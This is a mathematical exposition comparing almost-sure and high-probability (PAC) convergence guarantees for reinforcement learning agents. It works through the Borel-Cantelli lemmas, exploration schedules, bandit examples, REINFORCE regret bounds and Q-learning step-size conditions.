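# Almost-sure and high-probability guarantees for learning agents

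## What the two kinds of guarantee say

A learning agent, or learner, is a system that chooses actions, observes results and rewards, and changes its choices in response. Reinforcement learning is the study of such systems. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with planning, where the planner knows the true environment and only has to compute the best actions. A learner has to discover the environment by trial and error, and early results can be misleading because a good action may yield low rewards the first fifty times. Theorems about learners are therefore usually stated in terms of probability. An almost-sure guarantee is a proof that the learner reaches its target with probability one. A high-probability guarantee is a proof that it does so with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure, such as 5%, chosen in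 advance.

An almost-sure guarantee holds with probability one, but it may set no limit on how long the learner takes. Some learning problems admit a guarantee of this kind but rule out the usual high-probability one, even though the latter allows some chance of failure. Writing both statements out in full shows how this is possible.

### Agents, environments and the measure on histories

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a notation general enough for almost any learner. At each time step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability of each next action for every history. An environment μ gives the probability of each percept for every history and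 action. Both sets of probabilities may depend on the whole history. Much of the literature uses a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

A policy and an environment together give every finite history a probability, by multiplication:

μ^π(a₁e₁a₂e₂ …) = π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

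Here, each finite history stands for the set of all infinite histories that begin with it. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) that, for MDPs, these products extend to a unique probability measure on infinite histories. "With probability one" means probability one under this measure, which depends on both the policy and the environment.

The value of a policy is the expected future reward of following it from a given history. Leike and colleagues weight future rewards by a discount and divide by the total weight still to come, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. The optimal value is the highest that any policy attains from the same history. A guarantee compares the learner with a target value, which is often the optimal value but can also be the value that a human mentor achieves or, in the work of Palasamudram and colleagues,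 the highest attainable probability of ever reaching a goal state. The learner's error at step n, written Xₙ, is the target value minus the value of the learner's policy. Both values are calculated from the history the learner has already reached, so a learner stuck in a trap where no policy would do better can have an error of zero.

Regret is the total reward the best policy would be expected to collect over the run so far, minus the learner's expected total over the same period.

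Some learners also hold beliefs about which environment they are in. They start from a class of candidate environments and a prior w, which gives each candidate ν a probability w(ν) before any evidence arrives. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the sum of w(ν) · ν(h) over all candidates.

Leike and colleagues prove their guarantee for every environment in the class separately, under that environment's own measure.

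### Where "there is" stands

In the definition that Palasamudram and colleagues give, a learner converges asymptotically if the value of its policy tends to the optimal value with probability 1. Spelled out:

For every environment μ in the class, the following holds with μ^π-probability 1: for every ε > 0 there is an n such that Xₘ ≤ ε for all m ≥ n.

The standard high-probability guarantee goes by the name PAC, for "probably approximately correct":

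For every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is an N such that, for every environment μ in the class, μ^π(Xₘ > ε on at most N steps m) ≥ 1 − δ.

In Palasamudram and colleagues' version, N may depend on ε, δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the size of the task description, but not on the transition probabilities.

In the almost-sure statement, "there is an n" appears inside the probability, so n can vary with the history. One run may settle at step forty and another after ten billion steps, and there may be no step by which all runs have settled. In the PAC statement, "there is an N" appears outside the probability, so a single N, available before the run starts, covers all but a fraction δ of runs. "There is an N" also comes before "for every environment", so someone who does not know which environment the learner is in can still use N.

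*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) builds its argument on a waiting state like the following. At each step the agent moves to the target with probability q and otherwise stays where it is. It reaches the target with probability one if q is positive, and never reaches it if q is zero. Until the agent moves, an observer has the same data in both cases, and the chance that it has not moved after N steps is (1 − q)^N. Telling the cases apart with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 steps when q is one in a thousand, and about 3 million when q is one in a million. Some N is enough for any given positive q, but the required N grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no single N is enough for all of them.

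A non-negative function on states certifies that a policy reaches its target with probability one if the function's expected value drops by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no number of samples depending only on δ and the size of the MDP is enough to check a proposed certificate. They then show that this limitation disappears when a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities is known. Without such a bound, PAC learning is impossible for the goal of reaching a target state, but Palasamudram and colleagues construct a learner that converges to the optimal value with probability one.

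High-probability guarantees also differ in what the 1 − δ covers. Akshay and colleagues require that, for each n > N, the output at step n is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that errs independently with probability 5% at every step would satisfy this with δ = 5%, yet it would err infinitely often. Moving "for each n > N" inside the probability makes the guarantee much stronger, since at least 95% of runs then contain no error after step N. The PAC form limits the number of errors but not when they occur, so the last one may come after a million correct steps.

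### Almost surely, in probability, in mean

Probability theory has several notions of convergence for random quantities, and three of them matter here. For errors Xₙ that never fall below zero, the definitions in UC Santa Cruz's *Modes of convergence for sequences of random variables* (2017) come to this:

- almost surely: P(Xₙ → 0) = 1;
- in probability: for every ε > 0, P(Xₙ > ε) → 0 as n grows;
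- in mean: E[Xₙ] → 0 as n grows.

When the errors Xₙ lie between 0 and 1, as they do for normalised values, convergence to 0 in probability and in mean are equivalent. For every ε > 0, the mean E[Xₙ] is at most ε + P(Xₙ > ε), so it tends to 0 if P(Xₙ > ε) tends to 0 for every ε. Conversely, P(Xₙ > ε) is at most E[Xₙ]/ε by Markov's inequality, so it tends to 0 if the mean does.

Convergence in probability means that for every ε and δ there is an N such that P(Xₙ > ε) < δ for all n ≥ N. This has the ε, δ and N of a PAC statement, but it gives no formula for N, and N may differ between environments. Leike and colleagues accordingly describe convergence in mean as "essentially a weaker variant" of PAC without a concrete rate. They think concrete rates are probably unattainable for environment classes as large as theirs.

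Almost-sure convergence has an equivalent form that makes the comparison easier:

For every ε > 0, P(sup over m ≥ n of Xₘ > ε) → 0 as n grows.

The event inside the brackets is that some error above ε occurs at step n or later. As n grows, this event shrinks to the event that errors above ε never stop. Its probability therefore falls to the probability that they never stop, which is zero exactly when errors above ε almost surely come to an end. Checking ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... is enough, because the union of countably many events of probability zero also has probability zero. Almost-sure convergence thus requires the probability of an error above ε anywhere from step n onward to go to zero, while convergence in probability requires this only for an error at step n itself.

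An example from the UC Santa Cruz notes separates the two. Let the errors be independent, with Xₙ equal to 1 with probability 1/n and to 0 otherwise. The mean is 1/n, which tends to zero. But the chance of no error from step n to step m is

(n−1)/n · n/(n+1) · … · (m−1)/m = (n−1)/m,

and this tends to zero as m grows. However late one starts watching, another error comes with probability one. With 1/n² in place of 1/n, a similar product gives a probability of exactly 1/n for any error at step n or later, so the tail does die away. The Borel-Cantelli lemmas turn this contrast into a general rule.

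Real learning algorithms such as Thompson sampling show the same gap. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that its error converges to zero in mean for every environment in a countable class, but they also give a case where it does not converge almost surely. In the true environment a certain path is always closed, but for each k the class also contains an environment where the path opens after step k and leads to something better. Past evidence can never rule out a later opening, so the learner occasionally draws one of these environments, tries the path and loses a fixed amount of value. With probability one it does this infinitely often, even though the probability of doing so at any given step tends to zero.

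The tail form also shows what high-probability guarantee follows from an almost-sure one. In each environment, for every ε and δ, there is an N after which the error stays below ε forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a strong statement, but there may be no way to find N. Neri, Oliva and Pischke (2026), in *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory*, call a function that gives N from ε and δ a rate of almost-sure convergence, and observe that one can generally derive such rates only in special circumstances. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, note that in general no computable rate exists. One can often compute a "metastable" rate instead. One chooses in advance how long a quiet stretch should last, and the rate bounds how far one must look to find such a stretch, with probability at least 1 − δ. The stretch is finite,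 and the rate gives no guarantee about what comes after it.

### A learner that commits

Suppose a learner has a slot machine with two arms. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5; otherwise they pay nothing. The learner pulls each arm 600 times, compares the averages, and then pulls the arm with the higher average forever.

To bound the chance of a wrong choice, pair the first pull of A with the first pull of B, the second with the second, and so on. Each difference lies between −1 and 1 and has expectation Δ = 0.1. The learner can go wrong only if the average of the m = 600 differences is zero or less, that is, if it falls at least 0.1 below its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of m independent quantities, each confined to a range of width R, falls Δ or more below its expectation by exp(−2mΔ²/R²). Here R is 2, and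 the bound is

exp(−mΔ²/2) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.0498.

So with probability just over 95% the learner pulls the worse arm exactly 600 times in an infinite run. (Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payments and is loose here. A normal approximation puts the chance of a wrong choice nearer one in 4,000.)

The learner has no matching almost-sure guarantee. It has a small but positive probability of choosing wrongly, and it never revises its choice, so on those runs its value stays at 0.5 against a target of 0.6. Its value does not converge in probability either, because the chance of a 0.1 error stays the same after the learner commits. Exploration loses 60 units of expected reward once, while a wrong commitment loses 0.1 per pull indefinitely, or about 100,000 units over a million pulls.

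Someone who knows that the gap is at least 0.1 can lower the bound to 1% with 922 pulls of each arm, and to one in a million with 2,764. For every δ there is a learner of this type that meets it, but no single learner of this type meets every δ. The order of the quantifiers also matters in the PAC definition. Leike's thesis fixes ε and δ before the algorithm, whereas Palasamudram and colleagues fix the algorithm first and then require the bound for every ε and δ. Read literally, their definition implies an almost-sure guarantee, because a single learner that makes finitely many errors above ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ, makes finitely many with probability one.

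Small regret does not guarantee convergence either. In another example from Leike and colleagues, a learner keeps pulling the worse of two arms, but ever more rarely. If it pulls the worse arm, B, only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps and loses 2 units in expectation. But if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its error is at least some fixed positive amount at every one of those steps, so it does not converge to zero.

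### Why probability one is not certainty

With q equal to one in a thousand, the agent in the waiting state leaves with probability one. Still, the environment's rules allow every step of the infinite history in which it stays there forever. That history has probability zero because the chance of still waiting after n steps, (1 − q)^n, tends to zero as n grows. The chance is above zero for every finite n, and after 10,000 steps it is about one in 22,000. An event of probability one can therefore fail on some histories, and even if an agent will almost surely arrive, there may be no time by which it is certain to have arrived.

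In an experiment with finitely many outcomes, each of positive probability, an event with probability one must include every outcome, so probability one and certainty coincide. They can differ in infinite runs, and philosophers have asked whether the difference is an artefact of the mathematics. Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, starts from the natural thought that probability one is certainty, which is formalized as regularity, the condition that only the impossible has probability zero. He argues that regularity can't be saved by giving an endless run of heads an infinitesimal probability, one above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Let x be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss. The event that it lands heads on every toss after the first has the same structure, so it should also have probability x. But heads on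 every toss also requires heads on the first, which has probability 1/2, so x = x/2, and x must be zero even if infinitesimals are allowed. Critics dispute the step that gives the two events equal probability.

In theorems about learners, "almost surely" has its standard mathematical meaning, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The probability measure determines which exceptions these are. For example, the history in which the agent waits forever has probability zero if q is one in a thousand, but probability one if q is zero.

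## The Borel-Cantelli lemmas and summable failure probabilities

With probability one, independent errors with probability 1/n at step n go on forever, while errors with probability 1/n² eventually stop. Both probabilities tend to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. A sequence of non-negative numbers is summable if its sum is finite. The two Borel-Cantelli lemmas relate summability to whether events eventually stop occurring. In 1952, Chung and Erdős called the result "the basis of all theorems of the strong type in probability theory", meaning theorems about what happens with probability one.

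For a learner, the relevant events are failures of a bound on its error. We divide a run into stages, each a single step or a long block of steps, and let Aₖ be the event that the bound fails at stage k.

### The first lemma

If the probabilities P(Aₖ) are summable, then with probability one only finitely many of the Aₖ occur.

One proof uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the failures from stage n onward, this gives

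P(some failure at stage n or later) ≤ P(Aₙ) + P(Aₙ₊₁) + P(Aₙ₊₂) + …

The right-hand side is the tail of a convergent series from the nth term on, so it tends to zero as n grows. A run with infinitely many failures has a failure at stage n or later for every n. The probability of such a run is therefore at most the right-hand side for every n, so it is zero.

Another proof counts the failures. Let F be the total number of failures in a run. Stage k adds 1 to F if its bound fails and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is P(Aₖ). Expectations of non-negative quantities add up even over an infinite list, so E[F] = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …, which is finite by assumption. F is therefore finite with probability 1, since otherwise E[F] would be infinite. Estrada, Högele and Steinicke (2023), in *On the tradeoff between almost sure error tolerance and mean deviation frequency*, point out that the usual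 statement of the lemma concludes only that F is finite and leaves out its mean, which the proof also gives. With P(Aₖ) = 1/k², for example, a run contains about 1.64 failures on average.

Neither proof assumes that the failures are independent. The union bound holds however much the events overlap, and expectations add whether or not the quantities are related. This matters because a learner's failures tend to be dependent, since a learner that has collected misleading data by stage 10 usually still has them at stage 11.

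### The second lemma

If the events Aₖ are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability one infinitely many of them occur.

By independence, the probability of no failure from stage n to stage m is the product of the factors 1 − P(Aₖ). Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), this product is at most

exp(−(P(Aₙ) + … + P(Aₘ))),

which tends to zero as m grows. So for each n, a failure at stage n or later has probability one. All of these statements hold together with probability one, since there are only countably many of them, and together they mean that failures never stop.

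The second Borel-Cantelli lemma is false without independence. In an example from Durham University's *Probability II*, a single number U is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and Aₙ is the event that U is less than 1/n. Then P(Aₙ) = 1/n, and the sum is infinite. But if U is 0.03, the events A₁ to A₃₃ occur and no later one does. Infinitely many events could occur only if U were exactly 0, which has probability zero. The number of events that occur is therefore finite with probability 1, even though its mean is infinite, so the counting proof cannot be reversed to show that an infinite sum implies infinitely many events.

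The Durham notes also give a case where every Aₙ is the same event. If that event has probability 1/2, then infinitely many of the Aₙ occur with probability 1/2, whereas the lemmas give only probabilities 0 and 1. The learner that commits to one of two arms after 600 pulls of each is a similar case. It falls short by 0.1 at every later step if it chose the wrong arm, and at none of them otherwise.

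### Lévy's conditional version

A learner's choices depend on its past, so its failures and its explorations are rarely independent. *Probability II* has no remedy for this, but *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* (2013) credits one to Paul Lévy, who in 1937 replaced independence with conditioning. Let pₖ be the probability of Aₖ given everything that has happened up to the end of stage k − 1. Since pₖ depends on the history, it varies from run to run. Ying and Degenne (2022), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, wrote a computer-checked proof of Lévy's result in the language Lean. It comes to this:

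With probability one, infinitely many of the Aₖ occur if and only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite.

The only condition is that the history up to the end of stage k determines whether Aₖ has occurred, but the learner does not need to be able to detect whether it has.

When the events are independent, pₖ equals P(Aₖ) and the second lemma follows. Lévy's version also gives the right answer in both Durham examples. For the uniform number U, suppose the history shows which events have occurred. Then pₖ is (k − 1)/k as long as every earlier event has occurred, and zero once one has failed to occur, so the sum of the pₖ is finite in almost every run. For the learner that commits, pₖ stays at 1 after a wrong choice and at 0 after a right one.

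To prove that a finite sum implies finitely many failures, fix a number C and count a failure at stage k only if p₁ + … + pₖ is at most C. The expected number of counted failures is then at most C, so the count is finite with probability one. In a run where the whole sum is at most C, the count includes every failure. Taking C = 1, 2, 3 and so on covers every run with a finite sum.

For the other direction, *Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026) gives a short argument for a related setting, where the available information shrinks from stage to stage, and the argument carries over to a learner whose history grows. Start with R = 1 at stage m. At each stage, set R to zero if a failure occurs, and otherwise divide it by 1 − pₖ. (Stages with pₖ = 1 need no division, since a failure is then almost sure.) Given the past, the expected factor at each stage is 1, so the expected value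 of R stays at 1, or below it where such a stage intervenes. In a run with no failure from stage m to stage n, R has grown to at least exp(pₘ + … + pₙ). Markov's inequality then gives, for every t > 0,

P(no failure from stage m to stage n, and pₘ + … + pₙ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t).

If the sum is infinite, t can be as large as one likes, so the probability that failures stop is zero.

The same inequality is useful for exploration, where the event is desirable. Suppose that at step k a learner with two arms picks an arm at random with probability 1/k, and otherwise follows any rule based on its history. Whatever the history, it pulls each arm at step k with probability at least 1/(2k). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the learner almost surely pulls both arms infinitely often. The probability that it never pulls a given arm from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 is at most about 3.2%. If it explored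 with probability 1/k² instead, it would almost surely make only finitely many random pulls, after which it might never pull the better arm again.

*Localization of reinforced random walks* (2011) states Lévy's result for amounts as well as events. If the amounts are non-negative and bounded by a constant, then almost surely their sum is finite exactly when the sum of their conditional expectations, given the past, is finite. For a learner, the amounts can be the reward lost at each step, so the total loss in a run is almost surely finite exactly when the expected losses at each step, given the past, have a finite sum.

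### From stage bounds to convergence

High-probability bounds often apply to one stage at a time. The first lemma turns them into convergence with probability one as follows, where Xₖ is the error at stage k.

1. Prove a bound for each stage: P(Xₖ > εₖ) ≤ δₖ. Here εₖ is the tolerance and δₖ the allowed probability of failure.
2. Choose a summable schedule for δₖ, such as 1/k² or 2^(−k), and give each stage enough data for its bound to hold.
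3. Apply the first lemma. With probability one only finitely many stages fail, so there is a last failure, and Xₖ ≤ εₖ at every stage after it.
4. Let εₖ tend to zero. For any ε > 0, the tolerance eventually drops below ε. Once this has happened and the last failure is over, the error stays at or below ε. Hence Xₖ → 0 with probability one.

The learner that commits to an arm needs only a small change to fit this recipe. Let each stage open with 139 new pulls of each arm. For the rest of the stage, the learner pulls the arm with the higher average over all such exploratory pulls so far. By stage k it has 139k pairs of pulls, and the earlier Hoeffding bound for a gap of 0.1 puts the chance of a wrong choice at no more than

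exp(−139k × 0.1²/2) = exp(−0.695k) < 2^(−k).

So with probability one, the learner chooses the better arm at every stage from some point on. Consecutive choices are far from independent because they use nearly the same data, but the first Borel-Cantelli lemma does not require independence. The learner never stops making exploratory pulls of the worse arm, but if each stage is twice as long as the one before, these pulls make up a fraction of the run that tends to zero.

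This version assumes the learner knows that the gap is at least 0.1. A learner without that knowledge can shrink its tolerance over time. With εₖ = 1/k and δₖ = 1/k², it needs 2 ln(1/δₖ)/εₖ² = 4k² ln k exploratory pulls of each arm by stage k, which is about 920 at stage 10 and 184,000 at stage 100. Its chosen arm is within 1/k of the best at every stage except the finitely many that fail. Palasamudram and colleagues use the same method with δₖ = εₖ = 2^(−k) in their learner for reaching a goal state.

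### The same δ at every stage

If δₖ = 5% at every stage, the sum is infinite and step 3 fails. The union bound reaches 100% after 20 stages.

Suppose the probability of failure is exactly 5% at each stage. The probability of a failure at stage n or later is then at least 5% for every n, so the probability that failures never stop is also at least 5%. Its exact value depends on how failures at different stages are related. It is 5% if the same runs fail at every stage, as when a learner commits permanently to one choice. If the failures are independent, it is 100%, and failures continue at a rate of about 50 per 1,000 stages.

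It isn't enough for δₖ to tend to zero, either, since independent failures with probability 1/k recur forever.

In practice δₖ is usually an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be much smaller. A constant δ therefore neither proves nor refutes almost-sure convergence. To show through Lévy's lemma that failures go on forever, we would need lower bounds on the conditional failure probabilities whose sum is infinite.

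### When the last failure comes

The union-bound proof also limits how late the last failure can be. A last failure after stage n means that at least one later stage fails, so

P(last failure after stage n) ≤ δₙ₊₁ + δₙ₊₂ + δₙ₊₃ + …

For δₖ = 2^(−k), the sum on the right is exactly 2^(−n). For δₖ = 1/k², the sum is less than 1/n, because each term 1/k² is smaller than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, and these differences telescope to 1/n.

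| Schedule | Bound on P(last failure after stage n) | Stages until the bound is at most 5% | Stages until it is at most one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−k) | 2^(−n) | 5 | 20 |
| 1/k² | 1/n | 20 | 1,000,000 |

Almost-sure convergence alone may give no way to find a stage after which the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here we can find one from the schedule by taking n large enough that every later tolerance is at most ε and the remaining δₖ sum to at most δ. If we scale down the δₖ so that they sum to δ over all stages, the bounds hold at every stage simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

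The expected stage of the last failure can be infinite even when the failure probabilities have a finite sum. It is at most 1·δ₁ + 2·δ₂ + 3·δ₃ + …, which equals 2 for the schedule 2^(−k) but is infinite for 1/k². If the failures are independent with probability exactly 1/k², the chance of a failure at stage n or later is exactly 1/n, so the expected stage of the last failure is itself infinite, though the stage is almost surely finite. With the steeper schedule δₖ = 1/k³, the expected stage is at most about 1.64. Estrada and colleagues prove more generally that it is finite when the failure probabilities fall at least as fast as k^(−q) for some q above 2.

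### The price of a summable schedule

Judged by the table alone, 2^(−k) looks like the better schedule. But a smaller δₖ requires either more data or a wider tolerance. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which Palasamudram and colleagues use to estimate transition probabilities, applies equally to the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within

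√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true mean. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this width is about 0.043. If the learner checks its bound after every reward and uses δₙ = 1/n², then δ at that point is one in a million and the width is about 0.085. It would need about 4,800 rewards, rather than 1,000, to bring the width down to 0.043.

The ratio between the two widths grows roughly as the square root of ln n, from about 2 at a thousand rewards to about 2.8 at a million. Both widths tend to zero, so the 1/n² schedule slows convergence but does not prevent it.

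With one reward per stage, however, the schedule 2^(−n) makes the bound useless. The width at n = 1,000 is about 0.59 and never falls below that, because ln(2/δₙ) grows in proportion to n and cancels the benefit of the extra data. An exponential schedule needs stages that grow longer. The bound can be tighter if a learner checks it only when its data have doubled. At n = 1,024 the learner has reached its tenth doubling, so the schedule 1/k² gives δ = 1/100 and a width of about 0.051. But the bound then holds only at the doublings, not at every reward between them.

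A wider tolerance can also make the last failure come earlier. Estrada and colleagues illustrate this with an average whose chance of differing from its mean by more than εₙ is at most 2 exp(−nεₙ²/2). If εₙ = √(α ln n/n), this bound equals 2n^(−α/2), which is summable only for α above 2. At n = 1,000,000, α just above 2 gives a tolerance of about 0.0053 and a bound of about two in a million. Widening the tolerance to n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 and so about twice as wide, lowers the bound to about 4 × 10^(−22) and gives much stronger assurance that the failures are over.

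### From a regret bound to convergence: REINFORCE

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE*, apply the recipe to regret. REINFORCE is an algorithm that runs its current policy for an episode, estimates from the rewards how small changes to the policy would affect its value, and adjusts the policy accordingly. For a version of it in finite MDPs where an episode may start in any state, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for every δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after N episodes is at most a constant times

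N^(5/6) · (log(N/δ))^(5/2)

for all N at once. The constant depends on the MDP.

To remove δ from the bound, they set δ_N = 1/N² for the bound at episode N. These probabilities are summable, so by the first lemma the bound almost surely fails for only finitely many N. Since N/δ_N = N³, the logarithm becomes 3 log N. Dividing by N shows that the average regret per episode tends to zero with probability one, at a rate of N^(−1/6) · (log N)^(5/2) up to a constant. Zhang and colleagues state the conversion for a family of regret bounds and remark that it seems to be informally well known among theoretical computer scientists.

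Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, the conversion hardly changes how fast the bound grows with N. At a million episodes, replacing δ = 0.05 by 1/N² still makes the bound nearly ten times as large. If the regret bound were √N/δ, the same substitution would give N^(5/2), which is far worse than the trivial bound proportional to N.

Because this version of REINFORCE doesn't take δ as an input, the bounds for all values of δ apply to the same run, and one can use a different δ at each episode. A learner that fixes its amount of exploration from δ at the start has to work in stages instead, with a new δₖ for each stage.

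Because Zhang and colleagues' original bound holds for all N at once, the same conclusion has an even shorter proof. If we fix n and set δ = 1/n², then with probability at least 1 − 1/n² the original bound holds for all N, and log(N/δ) is at most 3 log N for every N ≥ n. The probability that the converted bound ever fails from episode n onward is therefore at most 1/n², whereas summing the separate failure probabilities gives a bound of only about 1/n. The Borel-Cantelli argument still applies more widely, since it would work even if the original bound held only for each N separately.

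The resulting rate is slow. Even ignoring the logarithm, halving the average regret would take 64 times as many episodes. When the logarithm is included and every constant is set to 1, N^(−1/6) · (log N)^(5/2) doesn't fall permanently below 1 until N is around 10^27. Most of this slowness comes from the original high-probability bound, which has the same powers of N and log N.

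## The case for guarantees with probability one

The case for guarantees with probability one starts from the fact that a person who deploys a learning agent usually sees only one run of it. A high-probability guarantee doesn't cover a set of histories with probability up to δ. If the actual run is in that set, the learner may stay wrong forever, like the one that commits to the worse arm after pulling each arm 600 times. Under almost-sure convergence, errors above any given ε eventually stop with probability one.

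A guarantee with probability one can also exist where no finite bound does, for example when a learner has to reach a goal state and some transition probabilities may be arbitrarily small. Similarly, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that no learner can keep its regret bounded in all environments with traps, but that one can still demand that it "make the best of whatever situation it finds itself in". Dong, Wang and Ross (2022), in *On the Convergence of Monte Carlo UCB for Random-Length Episodic MDPs*, add that regret bounds typically imply convergence only in expectation. A learner that converges only in expectation can still make large errors infinitely often with probability one, as Thompson sampling does in the example of the closed path.

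### Exploring forever while the estimates settle

A guarantee with probability one requires a learner to keep trying every action that might turn out to be better, so its exploration probabilities must sum to infinity. This is the exploration condition. The learner's estimates also have to settle, so the probabilities of estimation failures should have a finite sum.

Take arms A and B again, which pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5. At step t the learner explores with some small probability by picking an arm at random, and otherwise pulls the arm with the higher average so far. Suppose that after ten steps bad luck has left A with an average of 0.25 and B with 0.5. If the learner explores with probability 1/t², the chance that it never explores again after step n is

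(1 − 1/(n+1)²) · (1 − 1/(n+2)²) · … = n/(n+1),

or about 91% for n = 10. In such a run it goes on pulling B unless B's average falls to 0.25 as well. A's average never changes, because only a pull of A could change it, and the wrong belief lasts forever. If it explores with probability 1/t instead, exploration almost surely never ends.

Exploration at rate 1/t yields only about 14 exploratory pulls in the first million steps, so Hoeffding's inequality gives failure probabilities that fall too slowly to have a finite sum over steps. The sum is finite if it runs over pulls instead. Suppose each arm's rewards are listed in advance, and the learner reads the next entry whenever it pulls that arm. The average of the first n entries misses its mean by 0.05 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−0.005n), and these bounds add up to about 399. By the first Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability one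 only finitely many averages on each list miss by that much. Exploration guarantees that the learner pulls both arms infinitely often, so it eventually passes the last miss on each list. From then on, A's average is above 0.55 and B's is below it. The two conditions are compatible because the infinite sum of exploration probabilities runs over time steps and the finite sum of failure probabilities runs over observations.

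Late in the run, this learner pulls B with probability 1/(2t) at step t, so by Lévy's lemma it never stops pulling B. It pulls B about 3.5 times on average between step one thousand and step one million, and about another 3.5 times between step one million and step one billion. Yet the learner's value converges to the optimal value, because a policy's value averages over its future random choices. At step one million, the policy pulls B with probability one in two million, which lowers the expected reward at that step by 0.00000005.

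The earlier learner that pulls B on a fixed schedule lacks this protection, because at each scheduled step it pulls B with probability one. According to Cohen and colleagues, the key advantage of random policies is that they can explore infinitely often while their probability of exploring tends to zero.

### Exploration without a schedule

Some learning rules meet the exploration condition on their own. The gradient bandit algorithm keeps a number θ(a) for each arm a and pulls that arm with probability π(a), which is proportional to e^θ(a). After pulling a and receiving reward R, it makes two kinds of change:

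- it adds η · (1 − π(a)) · R to θ(a);
- it subtracts η · π(b) · R from θ(b) for every other arm b.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that the algorithm converges to the best arm with probability one if the constant learning rate η is small enough. They found that the updates prevent any arm's probability from falling faster than about 1/t, which is just slow enough that its sum over time is infinite. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to every constant η, provided that the rewards are bounded and no two arms have the same mean.

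The new proof first shows that the learner pulls at least two arms infinitely often. Suppose it pulled only arm i from some point on. By Lévy's lemma, the probabilities of the other arms would then have a finite sum over time. Every later change to any θ is at most a constant times one of those probabilities or their total, so all the θ's would stay bounded. But then every arm's probability would stay above some positive number, making the sum infinite, which is a contradiction.

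With two arms, the expected change in the better arm's θ is η · π · (1 − π) · Δ, where π is that arm's current probability and Δ is the gap between the means. This expected change is always positive. Because the agent pulls both arms infinitely often, the expected changes add up to infinity, while the accumulated noise grows more slowly. The better arm's probability therefore tends to 1. With more arms, the argument rules out the worse arms one at a time, starting with the worst. The agent may still pull some of them infinitely often, though their probabilities tend to zero.

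Natural and normalised policy gradient are two faster variants of the algorithm. With constant learning rates, both have a positive probability of pulling one arm forever, and that arm may not be the best one.

*Small steps no more* also reports simulations with four arms, where an earlier theorem would have required η to be below about 0.00007. All ten runs with η = 1 and all ten with η = 10 came very close to the optimum within a million steps. One run in ten with η = 100 and three in ten with η = 1,000 were still far from the optimum. This is consistent with the paper's own theorem, which guarantees convergence but does not limit how many steps it can take.

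### Step sizes in Q-learning

A bandit learner can average the rewards of each arm. In an MDP an action also changes the next state, and its worth depends on what the learner does afterwards. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a state s′, it makes the update

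Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Here γ is a discount factor below 1 and α is the step size. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true values with probability one. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* that Tsitsiklis, and also Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, proved the same result two years later by treating Q-learning as stochastic approximation. Stochastic approximation methods find an unknown quantity by making many small corrections based on noisy measurements.

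The learner has to visit every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair have to satisfy

Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞.

The first condition lets the estimate move any distance, so a bad starting value can't persist. Suppose the true value is 0, every measurement is exactly 0, and the estimate starts at 10. If the step size at the nth update is 1/(n+1)², the weight on the starting value falls only to (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2, so the estimate converges to 5 instead of 0.

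The second condition makes the noise die away, because each update adds noise with a variance proportional to α². With a constant step size of 0.1, an estimate of arm A's mean keeps fluctuating around 0.6 forever, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions, and for a single arm they produce the ordinary average.

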